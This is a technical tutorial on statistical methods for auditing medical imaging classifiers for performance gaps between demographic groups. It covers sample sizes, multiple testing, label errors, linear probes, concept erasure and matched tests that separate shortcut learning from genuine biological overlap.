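Accuracy can differ between groups even when neither error rate does. A classifier with 70% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate is 80% accurate in a group where half the cases are positive, and 88% accurate where a tenth are. In their paper on *meval*, a statistical toolbox for comparing groups, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) report that a skin cancer classifier's accuracy differed significantly between patient groups, but its AUROC did not. The accuracy differences apparently arose because the groups had different rates of malignancy. For the same reason, they warn against comparing groups by F1 score.

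AUROC needs no threshold. Within a group, the auditor pairs every positive case i with every negative case j and counts how often the positive one has the higher score s, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC}_g = \frac{1}{n_g^+ n_g^-}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left[\mathbf{1}(s_i > s_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}(s_i = s_j)\right]$$

This measures how well the classifier ranks the members of one group against each other, regardless of how their scores compare with another group's.

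### Splitting by attribute and true label

Research on shortcuts usually defines groups by attribute and true label together. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) gives the corresponding formula for worst-group accuracy, where ŷ is the classifier's answer:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{(a,\,y)} P(\hat{y} = y \mid \text{attribute} = a,\ \text{label} = y)$$

With a yes-or-no label, this is less exotic than it looks. Accuracy among a group's positives is its sensitivity, and accuracy among its negatives is 1 minus its FPR. For a two-valued attribute, worst-group accuracy is simply the lowest of those four numbers. In the first section's worked example, accuracy by attribute alone hid the attribute rule's failure, and the split by label exposed it:

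| Measure | Attribute rule, attribute present | Attribute rule, attribute absent | Evidence rule, either group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| FPR | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| AUROC within the group | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Comparing AUROCs between groups can also miss the failure. The attribute rule has an AUROC of 0.95 over all 10,000 cases, but within each group it gives everyone the same score, so it ranks them no better than chance. An auditor who compared only the two groups' AUROCs would find no difference.

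Sagawa and colleagues applied the same split to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. In their data, words such as "never" often appear when the second sentence contradicts the first. Dividing each of the three labels by whether such words are present gives six groups. Their ERM-trained network had an average accuracy of 82.5% and an accuracy of 65.7% in the worst group.

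The price of splitting is smaller groups. CelebA has almost 20,000 test images, but only 180 of them show blond men.

### How many cases a comparison needs

If a classifier is right with probability p and the auditor has n independent cases, the observed accuracy has a standard error of

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The observed figure lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true one about 95% of the time. For an observed 80% in a group of 50, the standard error is 5.7 points, so the margin is ±11 points. The 41.1% that Sagawa and colleagues found for blond men has a margin of about ±7 points, which is precise enough to establish a serious failure but not to rank two repair methods that differ by 3 points.

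Comparing two groups takes more data, because both figures are uncertain. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for planning this. With equal group sizes, the number needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)}{(\tau - U_{\text{tol}})^2}$$

Here τ is the gap the auditor expects and U_tol is the largest gap the auditor would tolerate, often zero. For accuracy, σ² is p(1−p) in each group. The two z values are 1.96 for the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. To tell 90% from 85%:

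$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.09 + 0.1275)}{0.05^2} \approx 680$$

If the auditor tolerates a gap of up to 2 points and wants to show that the real gap is larger, the denominator shrinks to 0.03² and the required sample size rises to about 1,900 per group.

The sample size for an error rate counts only the cases used to calculate it. To compare sensitivities of 90% and 85%, the auditor needs 680 people with the disease in each group, which means 6,800 people per group if one in ten has it. Even with unlimited cases from the group at 90%, the auditor would need about 400 from the group at 85%. Many audits of small minorities therefore cannot detect a 5-point gap, so a finding of "no significant difference" from one of them is weak evidence that the groups have equal sensitivity.

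### Gaps that appear by chance

Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy of 90% on each of ten groups, and an auditor tests it on 100 cases from each group. Each observed accuracy has a standard error of 3 points, and the lowest of the ten falls about one and a half standard errors below the true value on average. So even though the classifier is equally accurate on all ten groups, the auditor will report a worst-group accuracy of about 85% and a gap of about 9 points between the best and worst groups.

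Dividing the same data more finely makes this worse. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) points out that worst-group accuracy tends to fall as the number of groups grows, and suggests using several of the worst groups, such as the worst three, instead of one. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026), the lowest of just four group rates was 1.8 to 4.5 points below their mean, about the gap expected from chance alone.

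Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six common summaries of group differences, including the highest value minus the lowest, and found that all six exaggerate the true differences. An auditor who divides the same people into 15 age groups and 40 language groups will tend to find the classifier more unequal by language, even if the true variation is identical. They propose estimating the variance between the K groups and subtracting the part that sampling noise contributes:

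$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k}(Y_k - \bar{Y})^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \hat\sigma_k^2$$

Y is a group's observed accuracy and σ̂ its standard error. In the ten-group example, both terms average 0.0009 and cancel.

It is harder to calculate an interval for this estimate. The usual method is the bootstrap, in which the auditor repeatedly draws a new sample from the data, with replacement, and recalculates the estimate each time. But the data already contain sampling noise, and redrawing adds more. In simulations with 100 equally accurate groups, ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance never contained the true value of zero, with or without the correction above. Subtracting roughly twice the noise fixed this. When Lum and colleagues applied this double correction to an income classifier, apparent differences in sensitivity by race and by age were no longer distinguishable from zero.

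### Intervals, tests and small groups

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses a procedure that most auditors could copy. At a fixed threshold, it computes Wilson intervals for each group's accuracy, sensitivity and specificity (1 minus the FPR). The Wilson interval is a version of the ±1.96 rule that works better for small groups. For 40 correct out of 50, it runs from 67% to 89%. For 50 out of 50, it runs from 93% to 100%, while the ±1.96 rule gives a margin of zero. For AUROC, the paper uses a bootstrap interval from 1,000 resamples. It then tests each group against all the remaining cases.

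A permutation test is an alternative that works for any measure. The auditor shuffles the group labels among the cases, recalculates the gap and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the observed one. Plain shuffling assumes that the groups are alike in every respect, but two groups can have the same AUROC even if scores vary more in one of them. Sutariya and Petersen therefore divide each gap by its standard error before comparing the observed gap with the shuffled ones.

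Twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each of the 20 needs a p-value below 0.0025. Holm's version is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. Auditors can also run fewer tests. Comparing 20 groups pairwise takes 190 tests, while comparing each with a single reference set takes 20. They should choose the groups before looking at the results, since picking the worst-looking group and then testing it makes any correction invalid.

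Some groups are too small for any test. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* that if a classifier rejects 90% of the whole population, a group needs at least 35 members, all rejected, before the auditor can conclude that it is at a disadvantage. For small groups, they replace the usual interval with a Bayesian one, which stays valid but is often very wide. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports that almost half of the groups formed by combining traits in a diabetes dataset had fewer than 25 cases.

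One response is to borrow information from similar groups. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) combines each group's own result with a prediction from a regression across all groups, and obtains more precise estimates than either gives alone. This suits an auditor who wants a reasonable figure for every group. It is less suited to finding shortcuts, because it moves a small group's estimate toward the others even when that group fails in an unusual way.

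### Several images from one patient

All these formulas assume independent cases. Hospitals often X-ray the same patient several times, and a classifier that misclassifies one image will probably misclassify the next. If 100 patients have five nearly identical images each, the 500 images provide little more information than 100 would.

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by shuffling race labels among chest X-ray patients, so that any difference between the groups was due to chance. When they treated images as independent, tests at the 5% level raised false alarms in 52% of FPR comparisons, 21% of sensitivity comparisons and 13% of AUROC comparisons. When they resampled whole patients, each with all of their images, the rates were between 5% and 7%. Auditors without patient identifiers cannot make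 this correction and should treat small p-values with suspicion.

### Equal ranking, unequal error rates

Two groups can have the same AUROC and very different error rates at one threshold. Suppose a classifier's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and everyone in group B scores half a point higher than their counterparts in group A:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score without the disease | 0 | 0.5 |
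| Average score with the disease | 2 | 2.5 |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Sensitivity at a threshold of 1 | 84% | 93% |
| FPR at a threshold of 1 | 16% | 31% |

The scores of sick and healthy patients are equally far apart in both groups, so the classifier ranks patients equally well within each group. But a threshold of 1 is halfway between the sick and healthy scores in group A and closer to the healthy scores in group B, so group B gets more false alarms and fewer missed diagnoses. Moving group B's threshold to 1.5 would give it exactly group A's error rates.

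Sutariya and Petersen found this pattern in a chest X-ray model whose specificity for the label "no finding" differed significantly between racial groups, while its AUROC did not. Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds generally. They took nine public image encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of numbers) and trained a simple classifier on each one's output for each of 13 findings, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung. Each of the resulting 117 models had a single threshold, set to catch 80% of positive cases in validation data. Two of their datasets recorded race: MIMIC-CXR, from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and CheXpert, from Stanford Hospital.

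For each model, they took the highest group value minus the lowest. To find the gap expected by chance, they redrew the patients 1,000 times and subtracted each group's original value from its new one, which leaves only sampling noise. They then corrected for the number of models tested. The results for race within each hospital were:

| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant AUROC gap | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
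| Models with a significant sensitivity gap | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant FPR gap | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median FPR gap (expected by chance) | 11.8 points (3.8) | 5.9 points (2.9) |
| Median AUROC gap (expected by chance) | 0.060 (0.046) | 0.034 (0.033) |
| Median AUROC gap needed for significance, before correction | 0.082 | 0.065 |

In the typical model at the Boston hospital, one racial group received 12 more false alarms per 100 images without the finding than another. The gap in false positive rates remained significant in 88 models when the researchers averaged over comparisons of patients with the same hospital, X-ray angle and age band.

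The AUROC result is weaker than "none of 117" suggests. The last row shows that the test would usually have missed a gap of 0.06 at either hospital. When the researchers added noise to one group's scores, creating a median AUROC gap of 0.078, the test detected it only 64% of the time, even before correction. The 117 models also share the same patients, so their results are not independent. The study provides evidence for a large difference in false alarms and against a large difference in ranking. Lotfinia and colleagues themselves say that a non-significant result does not show that there is no difference.

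If the cause is a shift in scores, the group with the fewest false alarms should also have the most missed findings. In MIMIC-CXR, the same racial group had both the lowest false positive rate and the lowest sensitivity in 60 models, against 29 expected if the two were unrelated. Among Hispanic or Latino patients under 40, the models flagged a median of 13% of images without the finding and caught 50% of the findings. For White patients under 40, the figures were 28% and 70%. The pattern was faint in CheXpert, where it appeared in 48 models against 39 expected.

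The researchers repeated the tests on 299 more models, built on encoders they had trained in different ways. Again, no AUROC gap by race was significant within either hospital, while FPR gaps were significant in 259 models at one hospital and 140 at the other. Training the encoder on racially balanced data made no clear difference, and even an encoder with random settings gave a similar gap. The encoder's training is therefore an unlikely cause, but the final classifier, which always learned from labeled X-rays, could still be one.

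Results differed for sex and age. Sex gaps in AUROC were significant in only one of five datasets, mostly for an enlarged heart. Age gaps in AUROC, averaged over hospitals, were significant in 64 of the 117 models, so how well the models rank cases often differs by age.

The distinction saves effort in repairing a model. A group with shifted scores may need only a different threshold, which a later section covers, while a group whose cases the model ranks badly needs a better model or better inputs. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining thresholds before retraining, but did not test any method of changing them.

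### Shortcuts behind a shift

The half-point shift in the example could be a shortcut. If the disease was more common in group B's training data, the classifier may have learned to add half a point for signs of belonging to group B. Adding the same amount to every score in a group does not change that group's AUROC, so a classifier can have equal AUROCs across groups and still use a shortcut. The partial shortcut in CelebA, which gives men a lower blond score, would work the same way.

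On Waterbirds, a dataset with a known shortcut, a classifier can make far more errors on one group than it does overall. Octadion and colleagues used networks that output every label whose score passes a threshold, set so that the output should include the correct label 90% of the time. With one threshold for all groups, one ordinary network's output included the correct label for 89% of all test images but only 51% of images of waterbirds on land.

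But the same shift could occur even if the model had no way to tell the groups apart. Group B's patients without the disease may have other illnesses that look similar on an X-ray, which would raise their scores and produce an identical table of error rates. Distinguishing the two explanations requires testing whether predictions depend on the attribute, and the next sections describe such tests.

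A gap can also come from a shortcut based on something other than the trait under study. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that worked better for one sex. Rebalancing the training data by sex did not help, and neither did altering the parts of the images that differ between men and women. Researchers later found that the model was using chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and that these were not equally common in men and women. Once they balanced the test images for drains and wires, the model performed equally well for both sexes. Separate thresholds for men and women might have evened out the averages, but the model would still have misjudged patients by their drains. If drains had been equally common in both sexes, an audit by sex would have found no gap and missed the shortcut.

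### Gaps that the best possible classifier would have

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even a classifier that made the best possible use of its inputs would normally show gaps between groups, because groups differ in how hard their cases are.

Take a disease that affects half of each group. Some patients are clear-cut, with a risk of either 10% or 90% given everything the classifier can observe. Others are borderline, at 40% or 60%. The best rule says yes whenever the risk is above 50%, which is right for 90% of clear-cut patients and 60% of borderline ones. If 80% of group A but only 20% of group B is clear-cut, accuracy is 84% in group A and 66% in group B. Sensitivity has the same gap, and the FPR is 16% against 34%. Yet patients with the same risk get the same answer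 whatever their group, and no retraining on these inputs could do better. (Better inputs might. If the borderline cases are borderline because doctors ran fewer tests on group B, the gap reflects unequal care, though not a fault in the classifier's rule.)

Which comparison would explain such a gap depends on how the groups differ. For a classifier that does not use the group itself, Pfohl and colleagues distinguish these situations:

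| Name | How the groups differ | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Different mix of inputs, but the same inputs mean the same risk | The inputs |
| Label shift | Different prevalence, but the disease looks the same in both | The true label |
| Outcome shift | The same inputs mean different risks | Neither is enough |
| Presentation shift | The disease looks different in each group | Neither is enough |

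In the last two situations, a classifier that leaves out the group does not make the best possible predictions, because it treats everyone with the same inputs alike. Adding the group as an input could improve its predictions.

To control for a variable such as age, the auditor can compare groups within each stratum of that variable or reweight the data. In the reweighting method of Pfohl and colleagues, the auditor uses the control variable to estimate each case's probability of belonging to group B. The auditor weights each case by that probability, calculates accuracy over the whole population, and compares the result with group B's actual accuracy. In the example above, weighting all patients to match group B's mix of clear-cut and borderline cases gives 66% accuracy, so case mix accounts for the whole gap.

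The insurance results of Lotfinia and colleagues are a real example. Averaged over hospitals, AUROC gaps by type of insurance were significant in 59 of the 117 models. But 81% of the images from Medicare patients were of people aged 60 or over, compared with about 30% of those from Medicaid and privately insured patients. Within age bands, no AUROC gap was significant, and the number of significant FPR gaps fell from 116 to 18. Part of that fall is due to lower precision, since the median FPR gap shrank only from 8.9 to 6.3 points while the gap expected by chance rose from 2.0 to 5.4. Differences between hospitals can distort comparisons in the same way. All the Hispanic or Latino test patients came from MIMIC-CXR, and most of the Asian patients came from CheXpert. When the researchers pooled all patients, 40 models had a significant AUROC gap by race that appeared within neither hospital.

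Controlling for case mix can also hide a classifier's poor performance. Suppose a classifier does equally poorly on borderline patients from both groups because its training data contained too few such cases, and a better-trained network could have resolved half of them. The reweighted comparison would still attribute the gap between the groups to case mix. Pfohl and colleagues note that their method cannot distinguish a poor fit from difficulty inherent in the data.

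### Errors in the recorded outcomes

Every measure so far treats the recorded label as the truth. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 people in two groups have a disease, and that doctors have diagnosed all of them in group A but only half in group B. In group A, both classifiers below look perfect and are. In group B:

| Classifier | Measured sensitivity | Measured FPR | True sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
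| Reproduces the records exactly | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Detects every sick person | 100% | 11% | 100% |

The audit finds no gap between the groups for the classifier that misses half of group B's sick patients, but it does find one for the classifier that identifies every sick patient, because the 100 undiagnosed patients count as false alarms among 900 recorded negatives.

Missing cases can cause a similar problem. Pfohl and colleagues show that if entry into the records depends only on the group or on inputs the classifier uses, the best classifier for the recorded cases is also the best for the unrecorded ones. If entry depends on the true outcome as well as the group, for example because mild cases go unrecorded among uninsured patients, the same score can mean different risks in different groups. An auditor cannot detect either problem with group labels or a larger sample, and needs outcomes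 from another source, such as fresh diagnoses for a random sample that includes people the original process never tested.

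## Testing whether predictions depend on encoded demographics

Neural networks can predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, although radiologists generally assumed that an X-ray does not reveal it. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022), networks trained for this task reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. The researchers searched for the cue the networks used but did not find it. Body-mass index alone predicted race barely better than chance (0.55), and a model given age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. In most cases, networks did almost as well with a ninth of a chest X-ray as with the whole image.

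The finding caused concern because Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had already shown in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* that classifiers wrongly label sick patients as healthy more often in under-served groups. Networks that can recognize race might be using it to judge disease. The result may not hold for every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos. They predicted race less well, apparently through other traits that differ between racial groups, and did worse at new institutions.

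In both studies, the researchers trained networks specifically to predict demographics. But an auditor has a classifier trained to detect disease, and needs to know whether it encodes demographics and whether its predictions rely on them. In this section, a group is all the cases with the same attribute value.

### What a linear probe shows

Most networks turn an image into a list of numbers, the features x, and then compute a disease score as a weighted sum:

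$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

To build a linear probe for race, the auditor freezes the network up to the features and replaces the final weights w with new ones trained to predict race. The probe's AUROC on new patients measures how well a weighted sum of the features predicts race.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, showed why a successful probe does not establish reliance. They probed four networks for race on CheXpert, the Stanford X-ray dataset. Each figure is the AUROC for telling one racial group from the others:

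| How the network was trained | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| To detect disease, on all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| To detect disease, on White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| To recognize everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Not at all (random settings) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The photograph network had never processed a medical image, so it cannot have learned to use race as a sign of disease. Yet the probe worked as well on its features as on the disease networks' features. A probe's AUROC therefore depends heavily on what the images contain, and an auditor should always run the same probe on an unrelated network for comparison.

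The formula also shows how a network can encode race without relying on it. Suppose race shifts the features along some direction d. The disease score then changes by w · d, which is zero if w and d are perpendicular. The probe can still predict race from the features, because it finds its own direction and does not use w.

An auditor who has the final weights could compute w · d, but the result would be hard to interpret. For example, if older patients are sicker, the average difference between old and young patients' features includes signs of disease, which any good classifier will respond to.

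Glocker and colleagues instead plotted the directions in which the features varied most, and found no obvious overlap between race and disease. But scores for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) still differed for Black patients after the researchers balanced the test images by race, age and disease rate. They found no strong evidence that the network used race, but cautioned that their plots could miss a weak link.

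### Erasing an attribute from the features

A more direct test is to remove the attribute from the features and measure how much worse the classifier becomes. If d̂ is a direction of length 1 that carries the attribute, the auditor can project it out of every case:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot \hat d)\,\hat d$$

One projection may not be enough because other directions can carry the same information. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) therefore train a linear classifier for the attribute, project out the direction it uses, and repeat with a new classifier on what remains. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection along the difference between the two groups' average features gave about the same protection as 35 rounds of this procedure.

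Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, explain why. They prove that no linear classifier can predict an attribute better than a constant guess if, and only if, every group has the same average features. Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the averages equal while changing the features as little as possible:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[x])$$

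LEACE subtracts the overall average from the features and applies W, which rescales them so that they vary equally in all directions. P then picks out the part that is correlated with the attribute, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Finally, LEACE subtracts the result from the original features.

After erasure, the auditor retrains the final layer and compares its AUROC with the original. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, did this for 24 patient attributes and 10 X-ray findings. They used six foundation models, which are large networks that other teams reuse as a source of features. Three of the attributes show how far encoding and reliance can diverge:

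| Attribute | AUROC of the probe | Average AUROC lost after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

How strongly an attribute was associated with a finding explained about half the variation in these losses, and how strongly the model encoded it added almost nothing. Group gaps diverged from both. The AUROC gap between the best and worst of four racial groups averaged 0.071, and erasing race reduced it only to 0.070. So on these data, race was easy to read from the features, the classifiers made little linear use of it, and there was still a racial gap. (Part of that gap is probably chance, since some groups were small.)

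### Varying the encoding with ShorT

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, tested whether changing how much a model encodes age changes the gap between groups. Their method, ShorT, adds a second final layer that predicts the patient's age from the same features the disease layer uses. Training adjusts these shared features based on both layers' errors, and the researchers multiply the age layer's adjustments by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the features encode more information about age, and a negative factor makes them encode less.

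They trained 125 networks, using 25 factors with five random starts each. They used a linear probe to measure how strongly each network encoded age. They measured the group gap by how steeply the rate of positive predictions changed with age, separately among patients with and without the disease. If a shortcut causes the gap, networks that encode age more strongly should have larger gaps.

To check the method, they varied how strongly age was associated with pleural effusion in the training data. The correlations below are positive when stronger encoding went with a larger gap:

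| Training data | Age difference between patients with and without effusion | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Made more biased | 11.2 years | 0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Balanced | about 0 | −0.12 | 0.22 |

The comparison also provides some of the best evidence that how well a network encodes a demographic attribute does not determine how much its predictions depend on it. Among networks whose probes estimated age equally well, the average gap per decade of age was 47% for those trained on biased data and 1.6% for those trained on balanced data.

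ShorT also indicated a shortcut by race in detecting an enlarged heart, with a correlation of 0.47. Some of the alternative networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate. For acne, Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was not the main cause of a large age gap, although acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. However, the correlation for acne was 0.18 (p = 0.07), not much smaller than the 0.22 that counted as a shortcut for effusion, so the acne result is better described as inconclusive.

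ShorT also requires the training data and enough computing power to train many networks. It tests a training method rather than a particular finished classifier, and it doesn't measure how much harm the shortcut does.

### The matched erasure test

Age can be a real cause of disease. Brown and colleagues had to allow for this, and it also complicates erasure. Glaucoma is more common in older people, and both glaucoma and aging change the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. If erasing age makes a glaucoma classifier worse, the classifier may have been treating older-looking eyes as diseased, or the erasure may have removed real signs of glaucoma that resemble signs of age.

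Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, calls these explanations a shortcut and an overlap, and proposes a test to tell them apart. A classifier gains from an age shortcut only if age predicts the diagnosis. The test therefore compares cases of the same age and sex, where any remaining loss should come from an overlap:

1. Take features from a frozen foundation model, train a simple disease classifier on them, and record its AUROC.
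2. Project out two directions: the average difference between men and women, and the average difference between patients aged 60 or over and younger ones. Retrain the classifier and record how much AUROC it lost.
3. Pair each diseased case with a healthy one of the same sex whose age is within two years. Repeat steps 1 and 2 on the pairs alone.
4. Shuffle the ages and sexes among the paired patients, erase the directions calculated from the shuffled data, and record the loss. Do this 20 times and take the average.
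5. Subtract that average from the loss in step 3.

Step 4 is necessary because erasing any two directions can cost some accuracy. The result is the excess loss:

$$\text{excess} = \text{loss}_{\text{pairs}} - \frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20} \text{loss}_{\text{pairs, shuffle } k}$$

Sharma repeats the procedure with 20 random pairings. Sharma concludes that there is an overlap if the excess is positive in at least 18 of them and averages at least 0.001.

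The test covered two collections of retinal photographs and one of chest X-rays. PAPILA has 420 eyes, and its healthy patients are younger than its glaucoma patients. ODIR-5K has 6,713 eyes, and age is only weakly related to glaucoma. The X-rays came from the NIH, and the task was to detect cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). The brackets give the number of pairings, out of 20, with a positive excess:

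| Task | Foundation model | AUROC lost, all cases | Excess, matched on age | Excess, matched on age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, PAPILA | RETFound | 0.057 | −0.017 (1) | not run |
| Glaucoma, PAPILA | DINOv2 | 0.090 | −0.003 (8) | not run |
| Glaucoma, PAPILA | Dual-IFM | 0.032 | −0.010 (1) | not run |
| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K | RETFound | 0.022 | 0.008 (19) | 0.0003 (10) |
| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K | DINOv2 | 0.008 | −0.001 (9) | 0.0009 (10) |
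| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K | Dual-IFM | 0.021 | 0.003 (13) | −0.0005 (9) |
| Cardiomegaly | RAD-DINO | 0.016 | 0.002 (18) | −0.0005 (5) |
| Cardiomegaly | DINOv2-B | 0.026 | 0.006 (20) | 0.0000 (8) |
| Cardiomegaly | DINOv2-L | 0.023 | 0.008 (20) | 0.0002 (12) |

Erasure made every classifier worse on the full data. On PAPILA, the loss disappeared when the eyes were matched on age. The classifiers still reached AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.80 on the matched eyes, so they had also learned something about glaucoma itself.

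The ODIR-5K and cardiomegaly results depend on which group labels the auditor has. When Sharma matched patients on age alone, one glaucoma model and all three cardiomegaly models met the rule for an overlap. Matching on sex as well removed the excess in all four. An auditor without sex labels would have mistaken a sex shortcut for biology. An unrecorded trait could mislead an auditor in the same way, and neither retinal dataset records ethnicity. Sharma also did not match patients by hospital or camera.

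Sharma concludes that age and sex shortcuts best explain every loss, including those for pleural effusion, a fourth task with similar results. But two of the nine comparisons matched on both age and sex are inconclusive by the study's own counting rule: DINOv2-L for cardiomegaly and DINOv2-B for effusion.

### Checks with planted answers

A test that never finds an overlap is useful only if it would detect one that existed, so Sharma altered the data to create cases with known answers. To strengthen the age shortcut, Sharma kept all the ODIR-5K glaucoma eyes but chose younger healthy patients, which widened the age difference from 5.3 to 9.3 years. The loss for RETFound on all cases nearly doubled, from 0.030 to 0.058, but the excess after age matching, which the added shortcut should not affect, barely changed, from 0.006 to 0.005.

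To plant an overlap, Sharma shifted the features of diseased cases along the age direction, which made the disease look like aging at any age:

| Features | Size of shift (standard deviations) | AUROC lost, all cases | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIR-5K, RETFound | 0 | 0.022 | −0.001 |
| ODIR-5K, RETFound | 0.25 | 0.081 | 0.004 |
| ODIR-5K, RETFound | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.007 |
| Cardiomegaly, DINOv2-L | 0 | 0.023 | 0.000 |
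| Cardiomegaly, DINOv2-L | 0.25 | 0.048 | 0.010 |
| Cardiomegaly, DINOv2-L | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.024 |

The excess grew with the overlap but was always much smaller than the total loss, because the retrained classifier recovered most of the erased information from other, correlated features.

The test can also give false positives. When Sharma created artificial disease labels that depended partly on age, with no overlap, the DINOv2 features still met the rule for an overlap in three of six trials, with an excess of up to 0.005. Sharma treats 0.005 as the smallest excess the test can resolve.

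These checks support the cardiomegaly conclusion more strongly than the glaucoma one. In the chest X-ray features, a planted overlap that added 0.025 to the total loss produced an excess of 0.010, twice the resolution, so an overlap large enough to explain the real loss would probably have been visible. In the ODIR-5K features, a planted overlap that added 0.059 produced an excess of only 0.004. The entire real loss there was 0.022, so an overlap could account for all of it without being detected.

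PAPILA had only 79 pairs, too few to match on sex as well, and the excess for RETFound varied by almost 0.05 from one pairing to another, so the resolution there must be much coarser than 0.005. The shortcut verdict is still plausible, because nearly all of RETFound's loss (0.051 of 0.057) came from comparisons between age bands rather than within them.

### Testing a classifier from its scores

The matched test examines a classifier that the auditor trains on frozen features, which may differ from the one a hospital uses. Reliance depends on the final weights, and a deployed classifier's weights come from its own training data. Sharma suggests two statistics that need only the scores of the classifier under audit, along with patients' ages and diagnoses:

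$$\rho = \text{Spearman}(\text{score},\ \text{age} \mid \text{healthy}) \qquad D = \text{AUROC}_{\text{all}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{matched}}$$

The first is the rank correlation between score and age among healthy patients. The second is how much AUROC the classifier loses when the auditor tests it only on age-matched cases. Sharma used both to study fine-tuning, in which engineers continue training part of a foundation model on the disease task. The fine-tuned rows give the range over three runs:

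| RETFound glaucoma classifier | AUROC | ρ | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA, frozen | 0.826 | 0.26 | 0.042 |
| PAPILA, fine-tuned | 0.827–0.837 | 0.47–0.50 | 0.097–0.111 |
| ODIR-5K, frozen | 0.827 | 0.11 | 0.012 |
| ODIR-5K, fine-tuned | 0.910–0.912 | 0.15 | 0.011 |

On PAPILA, fine-tuning left the AUROC almost unchanged but nearly doubled the link between score and age in healthy eyes, which a developer monitoring only the AUROC would have missed. On ODIR-5K, fine-tuning improved the AUROC, and the gain persisted on age-matched eyes. PAPILA is both smaller and more confounded by age, so the comparison cannot show which of these caused the difference.

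Neither statistic is enough to identify a shortcut by itself. Scores may rise with age among healthy people because older healthy eyes look more like glaucoma, or because their photographs are worse. An ophthalmologist reviewed the 10 healthy PAPILA eyes with the highest scores and the 10 with the lowest. The high-scoring patients were 15 years older on average. She judged four of the high-scoring eyes suspicious, compared with one of the low-scoring eyes, a difference that could be due to chance. Glaucoma enlarges the cup at the center of the optic disc, but by her estimates the cup was on average no larger in the high-scoring eyes. She also rated the quality of 17 of the photographs. Five of the eight from the high-scoring set were fair or poor, compared with none of the nine from the low-scoring set. The classifier may have responded partly to image quality.

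### What linear erasure leaves behind

Projection and LEACE guarantee protection only against linear classifiers. On Sharma's retinal features, linear probes could no longer detect age after erasure, but a small neural network still could. For RETFound on ODIR-5K, the network's AUROC for recognizing patients aged 60 or over was 0.722 before LEACE and 0.721 after. If the disease classifier is also a neural network, it may continue to use age, in which case the auditor will underestimate its reliance on age. Probes used to check an erasure should be at least as flexible as the classifier under audit.

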